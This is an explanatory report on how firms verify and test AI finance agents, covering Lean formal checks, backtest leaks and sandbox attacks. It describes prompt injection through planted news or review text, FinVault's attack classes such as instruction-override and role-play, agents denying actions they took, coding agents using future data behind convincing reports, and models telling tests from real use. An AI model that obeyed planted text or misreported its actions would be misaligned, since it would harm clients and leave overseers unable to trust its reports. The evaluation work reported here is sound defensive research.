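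The second phase runs while the agent is working. Suppose the agent asks to buy 50,000 Apple shares. A separate program, the orchestrator, intercepts the request, extracts the details and looks up the capital available. It then turns the request into a mathematical claim that the order satisfies every stored rule. If the shares cost $200 each and the firm has $50 million available, the claim is that $10 million is no more than $5 million. This claim cannot be proved, so the system blocks the order and records why. When the kernel verifies a claim, the order goes ahead.

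Rashie contrasts this with guardrails that use a second language model to judge whether an action is allowed. Such a filter might stop 99.9% of forbidden trades, but an agent that attempted 10,000 of them would still get about ten through. A fixed check is better suited than a model's estimate to meeting the US market access rule, which requires brokers to have pre-trade controls that block orders over set credit or capital limits and orders with erroneous prices or sizes.

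Ordinary code that compares two numbers is as predictable as Lean, but Lean becomes more useful when a firm has many rules that interact. Amazon Web Services used it to prove that in Cedar, its language for access permissions, a "forbid" rule always overrides a "permit" rule, whatever order the program reads them in. A broker might want a similar proof that no exception for one client can switch off the exposure limit.

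Rashie reports no measurements of the protocol itself. The figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar, where the equivalent check in the programming language Rust took 7. This suggests that such checks can be fast, but Cedar checks access requests, which are simpler than trades that depend on changing prices and capital. Rashie plans to start with a trial in which Lean would check logged actions after the event and staff would compare the results with human compliance reviews. Until somebody runs that trial, there is no evidence for the claim that a firm could become "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

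The design also does not prove that the orchestrator's information is correct. If two requests arrive at the same time and the orchestrator uses the same capital figure for both, the kernel could approve two orders that jointly break the limit. The system blocks any action that it cannot prove compliant. This is a sensible default for purchases, but a client can lose money when the system wrongly blocks a sale in a falling market.

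### From legal text to formal rule

Lean can prove that an order complies with the stored rule, but not that the rule means what the compliance officer intended. The 10% rule could apply to each trade or to the day's trades combined, and "available daily capital" could mean the amount at the opening or the amount left when the order is placed. Suppose the firm starts the day with $1,000,000. If the rule covers each trade separately and uses the opening figure, the agent can place ten orders for $100,000 and spend all of it. If the rule covers the day's total, the agent must stop after the first order. Both versions compile, so Lean could correctly prove that all ten orders comply with the stored rule even if the officer intended a limit on the day's total.

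Rashie considers this translation the protocol's main weak point. An attacker might plant text that leads Aristotle to translate a forbidden action into a permitted symbol, and the kernel would then approve it. A fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols should reduce the risk, though the table itself must be correct.

Hall and Eiers provide some of the best figures on how often translation goes wrong. A typical covenant in their data limits a company's total debt to 3.0 times its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Their models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), translated each covenant into a formula once. Z3 then used the formula to check whether the borrower complied and calculate how far its earnings could fall before a breach.

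The models were trained without any human-written formulas. Another language model supplied the first examples, and after that the limits in the covenants served as tests. For a limit of 3.0, a correct formula must allow ratios of 2.94 and 3.0 and reject 3.06. On 143 covenants from real loan agreements, the main model answered 94.8% of questions correctly by translating the covenants into formulas. The model it was built on answered 64.8% correctly when it read the covenant and answered directly. However, Z3 could prove only 81% of the formulas equivalent to the reference.

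A lender has no reference formula to compare with, so Hall and Eiers tried comparing two separately trained translators.

| Result of the comparison | Covenants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Z3 proves the two formulas equivalent | 132 | 98.4% |
| The two formulas differ, or Z3 cannot prove them equivalent | 11 | 38.4% |

Disagreement between the two translators is thus a good reason to send a covenant to an analyst, but their agreement is less conclusive. Of the 132 formulas they agreed on, 19 still differed from the reference in some cases, mostly over effective dates. The two translators shared the first stage of their training and had learned some of the same mistakes. Translators from different model families agreed on only 78–79% of covenants, but on those they gave the right answer at least 99.9% of the time.

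These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The reference formulas came from two language models that agreed on how to read each clause, and no lawyer checked them. Hall and Eiers dropped the clauses on which the models disagreed. Covenants are also unusually easy to formalise because they state a numerical threshold that a solver can test, unlike a duty to treat customers fairly.

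*FinVerify* (2026) shows a similar weakness in checks on an agent's factual claims. A language model first organises the claim and the evidence, and fixed rules then accept the claim, reject it or abstain. On answers that took an agent several steps, the share of accepted claims that were correct rose from 56.4% to 76.7%, so almost a quarter were still wrong despite the fixed rules. *FinVerify* does not check whether an agent had permission to act, and leaves this to future work.

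### Why nobody has proved the language model

A proof about the language model would need a formal statement of what the model must do, and no such statement exists for the judgements that matter most in finance. The broker can write "no company may make up more than 10% of the portfolio", but the agent earlier met that rule with ten volatile shares from one industry. The broker could add rules to exclude other bad portfolios, but they still wouldn't define a suitable one.

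"Fair" has an exact meaning in order matching because only the prices count, but in lending it has several reasonable meanings that can conflict. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 60 of 100 in another. A lender that approved exactly those who would repay would treat all good borrowers alike, but it would approve 90% of one group and 60% of the other. A solver could check for either equal treatment of good borrowers or equal approval rates, but it could not determine which one the law should require or the public should want.

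*Lean4Agent* (2026), which uses Lean to model agents' workflows, notes that earlier work with Lean mostly dealt with subjects that have precise specifications, whereas an agent's result depends on the path it takes and on calls to a model that nobody can inspect.

The second obstacle is size. Current tools run out of time and memory long before they reach the general limits that undecidability results set on what any method can prove about programs. The best evidence comes from the annual competition that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The leading tools take a range of inputs to a network and calculate the range of values each layer can produce. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, 2x − y must lie between −1 and 2. If every output in the final range is acceptable, the tool has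 proved the property. If the range is too wide to tell, the tool splits the problem into smaller parts and tries again, which can take a very long time for a large network.

| Network in the competition | Parameters | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A sentence keeps its category when somebody rewords it |
| Aircraft collision adviser | 13,000 | Its advice is acceptable throughout a given range of flight conditions |
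| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | A tiny change in the pixels does not change the label |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Changing one or more pixels does not change the label |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a case that broke it. This is impressive progress, but the questions were narrow. The vision transformers are the models in the table most similar to a language model, since both use the transformer design, and the benchmark's designers had cut down their layers to make them easier to verify. The translators that Hall and Eiers call small are at least 90,000 times larger than these vision transformers.

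The properties do not carry over easily to text either. An image should keep its label when its pixels change slightly, but changing the single word "buy" to "sell" should change what an agent does. The sentence classifier avoids this difficulty by taking as its input a list of numbers that a larger language model has produced from the sentence. The proof covers a box around the numbers for the sentence and its known rewordings. A bank could use a classifier like this to screen messages before they reach an agent, but the proof would not cover the larger model or any rewording whose numbers fell outside the box.

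Verification tools have bugs of their own. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and a newcomer gave 955, partly because of a late bug. A bank that relies on such a tool would be wise to run a second one too.

Some researchers have looked for weaker guarantees that work on full-sized language models. *BEAVER* (2025) reports that sound verification of a language model's output distribution is practical, with tests on open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The method can determine whether each output is acceptable if the output's probability exceeds a chosen tolerance. But with a tolerance of one in a million, many different harmful outputs could each fall below that tolerance and still add up to a real risk for an agent that handles millions of messages.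 The probabilities also depend on the prompt, so a bound for one prompt does not apply to the next email the agent reads.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to put a rigorous limit on the chance of rare unsafe outputs, where earlier methods gave only estimates. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explores a more theoretical approach, relating transformers to simpler machines that mathematicians understand better. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (2026), the guarantees now available for large language models cover the software around them, distributions of prompts, test results or records of actions, but not the worst-case behavior of the model itself.

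### Signed payment mandates

In payments, cryptography can establish who authorised an agent to act. A payment mandate is a machine-readable statement of what an agent may pay, signed with the customer's private key. It might allow the agent to pay a named shoe shop up to $200 before Friday. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly this text, and changing $200 to $2,000 would make the signature invalid. Unless somebody has stolen the key, the customer cannot plausibly deny having agreed.

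Software can then compare each payment with the mandate's merchant, amount and date. A firm can prove this comparison correct much as the broker proved the exposure limit, and it has to avoid the same mistake. Two payments of $150 that arrive together could both pass a $200 limit unless the software reserves the money for the first before it checks the second.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the new protocols for payments by agents. With x402, which Coinbase started, a website answers a request with a price, and the agent pays and repeats the request. The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, also lets an agent pay in small signed vouchers against money held in escrow. Mao and colleagues judged it the most mature of the group in early 2026 and classed the Agent Payments Protocol as a research proposal without a widely adopted implementation.

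A valid signature does not show that a payment was wise. Suppose a planted review leads the agent to spend $190 at the named shop on shoes in a size the customer cannot wear. The merchant, amount and date all match, so the payment passes every check. Mao and colleagues list 12 ways an attack on one layer of a system can cause harm in another without triggering the second layer's defences. Planted text that leads to a properly signed payment follows this pattern. When the agent Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens, it controlled its own wallet, so the transfer was valid under the network's rules.

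Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that a market needs a way to establish who authorised an action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived, and to reconstruct what happened. A signed mandate establishes the first two. The rest requires delivery records and the agent's execution trace, particularly when one agent has hired another and the customer signed only the first instruction.

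A customer can reduce the risk by signing a narrower mandate, for one pair of shoes in one size at one price. The software can then check almost everything that matters about the purchase, but the customer has to choose the shoes first.

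## Tests on past market data

A broker can prove that no buy order will take the client's exposure above $1,000,000 and still not know whether the agent's orders are any good. Firms usually check this by backtesting the agent on past market data. A backtest costs little, and a firm can repeat it as often as it likes. But the result can greatly overstate the agent's performance if its language model learned in training how the test period turned out, or if the firm tried many strategies and kept the best.

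### How a backtest works

A backtest replays history one decision at a time. Suppose the broker tests its portfolio agent on data from 2022. The test program starts at the close of the first trading day and shows the agent the prices and news available by then. The agent replies with its orders, which the program fills at the next price the agent could have obtained, usually the next morning's opening price. The program then deducts trading costs and updates the portfolio. It repeats these steps for each decision and ends with the portfolio's value on every day of the year.

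Investors often summarise these values with the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of that excess return. If a portfolio returns 9% a year on average, Treasury bills pay 4% and the volatility is 10%, the Sharpe ratio is (9 − 4) / 10 = 0.5. A fund that keeps a ratio of 1 for many years has done very well.

The choice of shares can distort the result before the agent makes any decision. If the broker tests on today's largest companies, it leaves out those that were large at the time and later shrank or failed, an error called survivorship bias. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) used a list of 56 large US companies. Equal investments in all 56 would have returned 40.1% in 2020, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 17.2%, so an agent that picked from this list at random could have appeared skilled.

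Many researchers do not report how they dealt with such problems. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies of agents that placed orders in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 48 reported controls for survivorship bias, and 47 reported trading costs. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), the same strategy can also have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtest programs, so a broker would be wise to run an important test in two of them.

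### Information from the future

Look-ahead bias occurs when a test on past data lets an agent use information that was not available at the time. Matching news to prices by date alone can cause it. If a company reports good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes, the backtest pairs the headline with that day's closing price, and the agent can "buy" at 16:00 on news from 16:05.

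Wang measured how much a test's profits rise when it trades on headlines before they were published. The test used a simple rule that buys a share after good results or a raised outlook and bets against it after bad results or a lowered outlook. When the test matched headlines by date and traded at the close, the rule earned 0.320% per trade. When each headline appeared at its publication time and the rule traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.067% per trade. All the profit in the first test came from 178 headlines published after the close.

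A careful engineer can correct timestamps, but it is harder to keep a language model from using what it learned in training. A model trained on thousands of articles about Nvidia's rise in 2023 may choose Nvidia in a backtest that starts in January 2023, even if every item in its prompt is correctly dated.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published agent designs on market data from before and after their model's training cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. All five (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded NASDAQ-100 shares from April to September 2021, which the training text could have covered, and from July to December 2024, which it could not. The market rose by similar amounts in the two periods, 13.79% and 13.35%.

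Every design did much worse in 2024 than in 2021. The total return fell by between 50% (TradingAgents) and 72% (FinMem), and the Sharpe ratio by between 51% (QuantAgent) and 62% (FinCON). A design with a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 in 2021 would have dropped to roughly 0.8 to 1.0 in 2024.

Li and colleagues also tested memory directly. They asked GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on a given day. Average scores ranged from 85% on questions about prices to 93% on questions about how shares had reacted to events. In another test, they altered the agents' input data, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the prices with random ones. The agents made the same prediction as before in 69% to 82% of cases.

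Further training can make the problem worse. When Li and colleagues trained two small open models on market data that included the test months, accuracy on those months rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. The models' accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth. A bank that adapts a model to its own market records could see the same improvement and mistake it for skill.

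Li and colleagues conclude that the returns collapse to a "statistical zero" after the cutoff, but their figures support a weaker claim. A fall of 50% to 72% leaves part of the return, and six months of trading is too short to distinguish a small edge from none. A strategy can also perform differently in two periods in which the index rises equally. Testing a fixed trading rule, with no language model, on both periods would help show how much of the fall was due to the market. An agent that keeps its prediction when the data change may also be ignoring its inputs for reasons other than memory. The 2,000 questions provide the strongest evidence that the models can recall the past, but they don't show that the agents use this knowledge when trading.

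### Whether any excess return survives

In two studies from November 2026, Wang closed these leaks and measured what was left. The first covers three stretches of the US market: 2020, 2022 and 2026 up to 11 November. The agents decided after every fifth close, received only headlines published before that close, and traded at the next opening price with realistic costs. Most models traded each period both with the real company names and "blind", with aliases for companies, day numbers for dates and prices rescaled to start at 100. The blind runs gave these returns:

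| | 2020 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six language models (lowest and highest average) | +0.9% to +25.4% | −8.4% to +1.4% | −0.6% to +8.1% |
| Simple trend-following rule | +67.4% | −5.9% | +19.0% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +17.2% | −18.6% | +12.1% |

In 2022 all six models lost less than the index, but on an average day they had only 44% of their money in shares. When the market falls by 18.6%, a portfolio with 44% in typical shares and the rest in cash loses about 8%, so the models' smaller losses are not in themselves evidence of skill.

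To separate this kind of exposure from skill, Wang fitted an equation to each run's daily returns:

return above Treasury bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + error

The four b's measure how closely the portfolio moved with the market, with small companies relative to large ones, with growth companies and with recent winners. An investor can buy most of these exposures cheaply through index funds. Alpha is the remaining return, which an agent would have to earn by choosing shares well.

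None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. This is weak evidence about any single run, because the typical standard error was 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance. But the average alpha over all runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a worthwhile average alpha very unlikely for these models.

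Wang also replaced the share in each decision with a random share from the same sector on the same day. The agents ranked at the 54th percentile of these random choices, while a run with no skill would on average rank at the 50th. When two of the models traded without headlines, their returns barely changed.

Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, looked for skill in individual decisions because a portfolio's overall return might hide it. Five models decided whether to trade before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 price falls of at least 3% on bad news. No agent reliably beat buying every time.

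The largest gain came from an agent built on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. On announcements from before its training cutoff, it earned 0.326% per announcement when given the company's name and 0.014% when not. On announcements after the cutoff, it lost 0.255% per announcement when given the name. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, given only the company's ticker and the dates, correctly guessed the direction of the share's move for 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after it.

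Memory does not always inflate a backtest, however. For the other three models that covered all the announcements, names made almost no difference. In the first study, GPT-5.6 Luna's guesses from memory of individual shares' moves in 2022 had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, yet its forecasts were no better when it was given the names. A firm therefore has to measure the effect for its own agent, and asking the model about the test period without giving it any data is an easy way to start.

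In these tests, the models earned no excess return once the leaks were closed. The two studies share an author and a dataset, so their results are not fully independent. They tested small to mid-sized models on shares of very large companies, whose prices adjust quickly to news. A stronger model trading shares of smaller companies might do better.

*FinCutBench* (2026) lists other remedies: training models only on text from before a given date, changing how a model generates answers so that it relies less on remembered outcomes, and testing in live markets. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares a strategy with a portfolio built entirely from what the model remembers of past currency returns, to separate the part of the strategy's return that memory could explain.

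### Look-ahead freedom as a testable property

A backtest is free of look-ahead if changing the data from after a decision cannot change the decision. For two market histories D and D′:

if D and D′ are identical up to time t, then decision(D, t) = decision(D′, t)

A tester can check this without understanding how the agent works. A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so Wang's check reuses the model's recorded replies and compares the prompts. The tester chooses a cut day, replaces every later price and headline with a random one, and reruns the test. If every prompt up to the cut matches the original run byte for byte, no later data can have reached the model through its prompts.

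To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs, 48 leaks in all. They included headlines matched by date, headline times set four hours too early, and the next day's return placed in the prompt. The check caught 36 and missed 12, all in 2026, because of where the cut days fell.

Suppose the agent decides at the close on days 10 and 15, and the cut falls on day 12. A faulty program includes headlines from the evening of day 10 in the prompt for that day's close. Those headlines date from before the cut, so neither they nor the prompt changes, and the run passes. If the cut falls on day 10, the evening's headlines become random and the prompt changes, which reveals the leak. With the cuts moved to decision days, the check caught all 48 leaks and raised no false alarms.

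This test covers only a few chosen days, so it is not a proof. It also cannot detect what the model learned in training. An agent that remembers the crash of March 2020 may sell in February 2020 regardless of the random prices in the file for March, and it will pass. To test the model's memory in the same way, a tester would have to retrain the model on an invented history, which is hardly practical for a commercial model. Blind runs and data from after the training cutoff are the realistic substitutes.

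A firm may also ask an agent to write the backtest, which adds opportunities for leaks. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on ten such tasks, three times each. A language model played an investor with a strategy in mind. The agent had to learn the strategy by asking questions, collect data from the web up to a set date, and run the backtest. Programs then checked the files it delivered.

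In 55 of the 120 sessions, all the data came from before the set date, and in 63, every trade came after the signal meant to trigger it. The checking program could not reproduce the reported returns from the trades in any session. The simulated investor was still satisfied in 35 sessions, and in 15 of these the agent had used later data or filled a trade before its signal. This is a good reason for a firm to check an agent's files with a program rather than rely on how convincing its report looks. A five-minute limit interrupted 70% of the agents' turns, so they would probably have done better with more time. An agent that kept notes on its mistakes eventually passed all ten tasks, typically after about 35 attempts at each.

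### The best of many tries

A backtest with no leaks can still mislead if it is the best of many. If 100 people each toss a coin ten times, at least one of them will probably get nine or more heads, but nobody would expect that person to keep doing so. A firm that tests 100 strategies and releases the one with the best backtest makes the mistake of expecting this kind of luck to continue.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) uses a formula for the Sharpe ratio that the best of N independent strategies without any skill would reach on average:

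SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of a Sharpe ratio estimate, γ is a constant of about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For an annual Sharpe ratio, V is roughly 1 divided by the number of years of data, so with one year it is about 1. With 100 tries:

SR₀ ≈ 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 ≈ 2.5

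An investor who saw only this backtest would think the strategy was superb, but it has no skill at all. The formula gives these values for other cases:

| Independent tries | One year of data | Five years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio, which Bailey and López de Prado introduced in 2014, compares a strategy with this level of luck instead of with zero:

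DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ × SR + (g₄ − 1)/4 × SR²)]

SR and SR₀ are now daily figures, T is the number of days, and Φ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The skewness g₃ measures whether returns lean towards large gains or large losses, and the kurtosis g₄ measures how common extreme days are. For returns that follow a normal distribution, g₃ is 0 and g₄ is 3.

Suppose a strategy has an annual Sharpe ratio of 3.0 over one year, with normally distributed returns. If the firm tried no other strategy, SR₀ is zero and the formula gives more than 0.99, but if this was the best of 100, it gives about two-thirds. The best of 100 would need a Sharpe ratio of about 4.2 to reach 0.95, a common threshold in statistics. A value near 1 means that luck among that many tries would rarely produce such a result. The value is not the probability that the strategy will make money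 next year.

Strategies found in real searches can fall well short of the threshold. *From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) examines 901 versions of a strategy that trades PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares, and the best had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.423. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* had 545 trials and 139 days of test data. SR₀ was therefore 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 annualized, far above what any of its strategies achieved.

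The method's weak point is N, the number of strategies tried, because people forget the versions they discarded and an AI agent can write and test hundreds of strategies overnight. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes N from a ledger the software keeps of every distinct strategy the search evaluated, including each refinement, rather than from the researchers' estimate. For the portfolio agent, such a ledger should also include each rewritten prompt and change of model.

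Repeated runs should be recorded too. In Wang's first study, two runs of the same model that differed only in the random seed (the number that sets a run's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A vendor could therefore run a mediocre agent ten times and show a bank only the best run, without altering any figures.

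Counting every ledger entry as a separate trial can be too strict, because 100 slightly different versions of a rule will mostly make and lose money at the same times. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) therefore uses an effective number of independent trials, which is smaller than the total. The count can also be too low, because no ledger includes the strategies that other investors tried and abandoned before a successful one reached the model's training text.

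### How much a good backtest should count

Testing only on data from after the training cutoff prevents the model from relying on memory, but it may leave only a few months of data, and ruling out luck takes far more. According to *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019), a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs 43 years of data before a researcher can be 99.9% confident that the result differs from noise. At 95% confidence, the same calculation gives about 15 years. A firm would have stopped using the model long before it collected that much data from after the cutoff.

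Ye, Han and colleagues argue in *The Alpha Illusion* (2026, cited in *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents*, 2026) that firms should not treat the alpha reported for language-model trading agents as evidence for deployment. The studies above give good reason to agree. A high return can come from a headline with the wrong timestamp, a crash that was in the model's training data, a rising market or picking the best of 100 tries, and a firm cannot tell which from the return alone.

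A backtest can provide stronger evidence against a strategy than for one. The biases described here mostly make an agent's results look better, so an agent that loses money despite them is probably not worth a more expensive test.

Some agents don't need alpha. The broker's client wants a portfolio that stays near its target mix, and a backtest can show whether the agent kept it there at a reasonable cost. Agents seem to be better at this kind of task. In Wang's first study, one rule added to the prompt required GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% of the portfolio in cash in uncertain or falling markets. The share of money in stocks fell in all six pairs of runs, by an average of 30.3 percentage points. Remembering past prices does little to help an agent follow such a rule, and luck matters less because each test contains dozens of decisions to check. The broker still has to include some difficult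 periods in the backtest, since an agent that keeps to the mix in a calm year may not do so in a crash.

### What returns hide

A return also does not show why an agent succeeded. An agent that expects a crash every month will hold safe assets and do well in a falling market, even though its view of the economy is usually wrong. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) proposes splitting the agent's decision into layers and checking each one separately.

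| Layer | Question for the validator |
|---|---|
| Beliefs | When the agent gives a recession a 30% chance, does one occur about 30% of the time? |
| Forecasts | Do the returns it expects move with the returns that follow? |
| Actions | Do its portfolios do better than a simple benchmark? |
| Utility | Is it pursuing what the client actually wants? |

The framework assumes that the agent makes decisions in a world it can only partly observe. For example, the agent cannot directly observe whether the economy is in a crisis, so it has to infer this from prices and other data. If its beliefs are wrong, better forecasting formulas will not correct them. The utility layer covers cases like the retired client in the first example, whose agent could fail her even if it picked shares perfectly for an investor with thirty years to wait.

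Dixon scores beliefs with the Brier score, which measures how far the agent's probabilities were from what happened:

BS = (1/T) × Σₜ Σₖ (bₜₖ − yₜₖ)²

For each period t and each possible state k, b is the probability the agent gave, and y is 1 if the state occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose there are only two states, and the agent assigns 80% to a crisis and 20% to calm. If the crisis comes, the score is (0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08. If it does not, the score is 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28. Lower scores are better, and an agent cannot improve its expected score by reporting a probability that differs from its own estimate.

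In the case study, an OpenAI model received market and economic data each month and assigned a probability to each of five states of the economy. A conventional program used these probabilities to calculate expected returns and then to build a portfolio of shares in seven large US companies, a gold fund and a long-term US government bond fund. The data covered June 2024 to June 2026, and Dixon assessed the model's probabilities at 18 monthly decisions.

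The agent did well on measures of return and risk. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.68 was the highest of the six strategies, and its largest fall from a peak, 7.8%, was the smallest. A portfolio with equal amounts of each asset earned more (23.1% a year compared with 15.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was lower (1.26) and its largest fall was bigger (11.8%). The agent also came first on utility, which Dixon calculated as return minus a penalty for risk.

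The agent's beliefs were much worse. It gave a crisis an average probability of 55%, and Dixon notes that this stayed high although markets were fairly benign. Since nobody can observe the true state, Dixon labelled each period afterwards from the returns that followed. The last column below, calculated from Dixon's figures, shows how an agent with no information would have scored by giving every state a 20% probability each time.

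| State | Average probability | How often it occurred | Agent's Brier score | Score for a constant 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% | 0.255 | 0.207 |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% | 0.202 | 0.173 |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% | 0.142 | 0.140 |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% | 0.022 | 0.040 |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% | 0.336 | 0.240 |
| Total | | | 0.957 | 0.800 |

The agent would have scored better by giving all five states the same probability every month. Its one success was giving less than 20% to recession, which never occurred. Dixon singles out inflation shock as almost perfectly calibrated, but only the averages match, and they could match even if the agent raised the probability in the wrong months.

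The evidence for false alarms is weaker than the averages suggest. The agent's probabilities implied about 10 crises in the 18 periods, while the labels marked 6, and a gap of that size could be chance (p = 0.065). There is stronger evidence that the agent underestimated how often good times occurred, since its probabilities implied about one AI boom and the labels marked five (p = 0.001).

This pattern may explain part of the good result. An agent that constantly expects a crisis tends to hold safer assets, which limits losses but gives up some return in a rising market, as happened here. Dixon argues instead that the beliefs improved decisions, because the Sharpe ratio was 1.68 with them and 1.60 without them. But over 18 months, a single Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.8. The uncertainty about the difference is smaller because the two versions held similar assets, but a difference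 of 0.08 is still very weak evidence that the beliefs helped.

Dixon calls the study a proof of concept, and it is one author's test of one strategy. The comparison may also need checking, because two of the benchmarks, equal weight and risk parity, have identical results on every measure. Risk parity normally holds less of the more volatile assets, so it should not match an equal split between Nvidia shares and government bonds. Dixon also reports no test of whether the language model had memorized anything about the two years.

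Despite these problems, the test shows the value of scoring an agent's beliefs as well as its returns. A bank that looked only at the returns would have approved this agent, but the belief scores would have led it to ask why the agent expected a crisis more often than not. Those scores were possible only because Dixon's design made the model state its probabilities before choosing a portfolio. If an agent goes straight from the news to an order, the validator has no beliefs to score, so a firm that wants this evidence has to build that step into the agent before testing begins.

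## Controlled tests of agents in sandboxes

A backtest gives an agent real historical data. Once deployed, the broker's portfolio agent may also read a fake news story or get a message from somebody pretending to be the client. Firms can test how it responds to such inputs in a sandbox, where its actions have no real effect. A failure is good evidence that the agent is not ready, but a pass is weaker evidence that it is ready. A real attacker may try something the testers did not, and some models can tell a test from real use.

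### How a sandbox test works

The tester first copies the systems the agent will use, such as client records, accounts and the tools that place orders. The agent must be able to change this copy, because if the order tool only returned "order placed" and changed nothing, the tester could not see whether a series of orders had exceeded the client's exposure limit.

The tester then gives the agent a task and explicit rules. The task might be to rebalance the client's portfolio after reading the day's news, and one article might contain a planted sentence telling the reader to put $50,000 into a small mining company. Under the rules, the agent must treat news as information and never as an instruction. When the agent stops, a program compares the client's records before and after the test, searches the log for forbidden steps, and checks the agent's message to the client against what the agent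 did. The tester should also run the task without the planted sentence, because an agent that never places an order will never act on that sentence but is no use to the client.

A sandbox can either block forbidden actions or let them happen and record them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used both approaches in a simulated bank ledger that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting larger payments to avoid the limit. Recording measures the damage the agent would do if nothing stopped it, and blocking measures how often it tries. For example, if an agent attempts 40 forbidden transfers in 1,000 runs and a check outside the agent stops them all, no money moves, but the firm learns how much it depends on that check.

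Testers need the action log because an agent can misreport its own actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, built a simulated retail bank with 13 tools that could change its records and a manual based partly on EU rules. Customers made requests, such as for a refund or to withdraw from a loan, and objected once if the correct answer was no. A program used the log and the messages sent to score 3,120 conversations, and found violations in about 9% of them.

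In 26% of these violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken. For example, it might process a withdrawal after the 14-day deadline and write that it could not do so. Somebody reading only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal. Two language models identified these denials and a person did a blind check. Huyut treats the figure as exploratory.

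### Hostile tests in FinVault

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinVault*, built 31 sandboxes from real regulatory cases in areas such as lending, insurance, payments and anti-money-laundering. Each has a database the agent can change, permission checks and an audit log. Together they contain 107 vulnerabilities, such as a way around an authorisation check or a way to hide a violation from the log. Yang and colleagues tried eight attack techniques on each vulnerability and added 107 legitimate requests, which makes 963 test cases. Their main measure is:

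attack success rate = attacks that led to a forbidden outcome / attacks tried

They tested ten models without any added defences. These are some of the results:

| Model | Attack success rate | Vulnerabilities that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 21% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 41% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 27.1% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71% |
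| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86% |

The last column matters more to a bank, since an attacker who fails with one technique can try the next. It also shows that successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios. If each attack on Claude Haiku 4.5 had an independent 6.7% chance of success, the eight techniques together would exploit about 43% of the vulnerabilities, but they exploited only 26%. A firm that sees this pattern can look for what the weak scenarios have in common and perhaps take those decisions away from the agent.

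The eight classes of attack had these average success rates, calculated here across the ten models:

| Class of attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Giving the agent a fictional role | 33% |
| Telling it to ignore earlier instructions | 31% |
| Presenting the request as hypothetical | 31% |
| Appealing to emotion | 28% |
| Claiming to have authority | 25% |
| Inserting commands formatted as data | 23% |
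| Leading up to the request gradually | 23% |
| Disguising the text in a code | 21% |

The most successful attacks changed how the request looked to the model. Yang and colleagues write that gradual attacks succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max, but their results list 38.3% for that technique, so the lower figure is safer to use.

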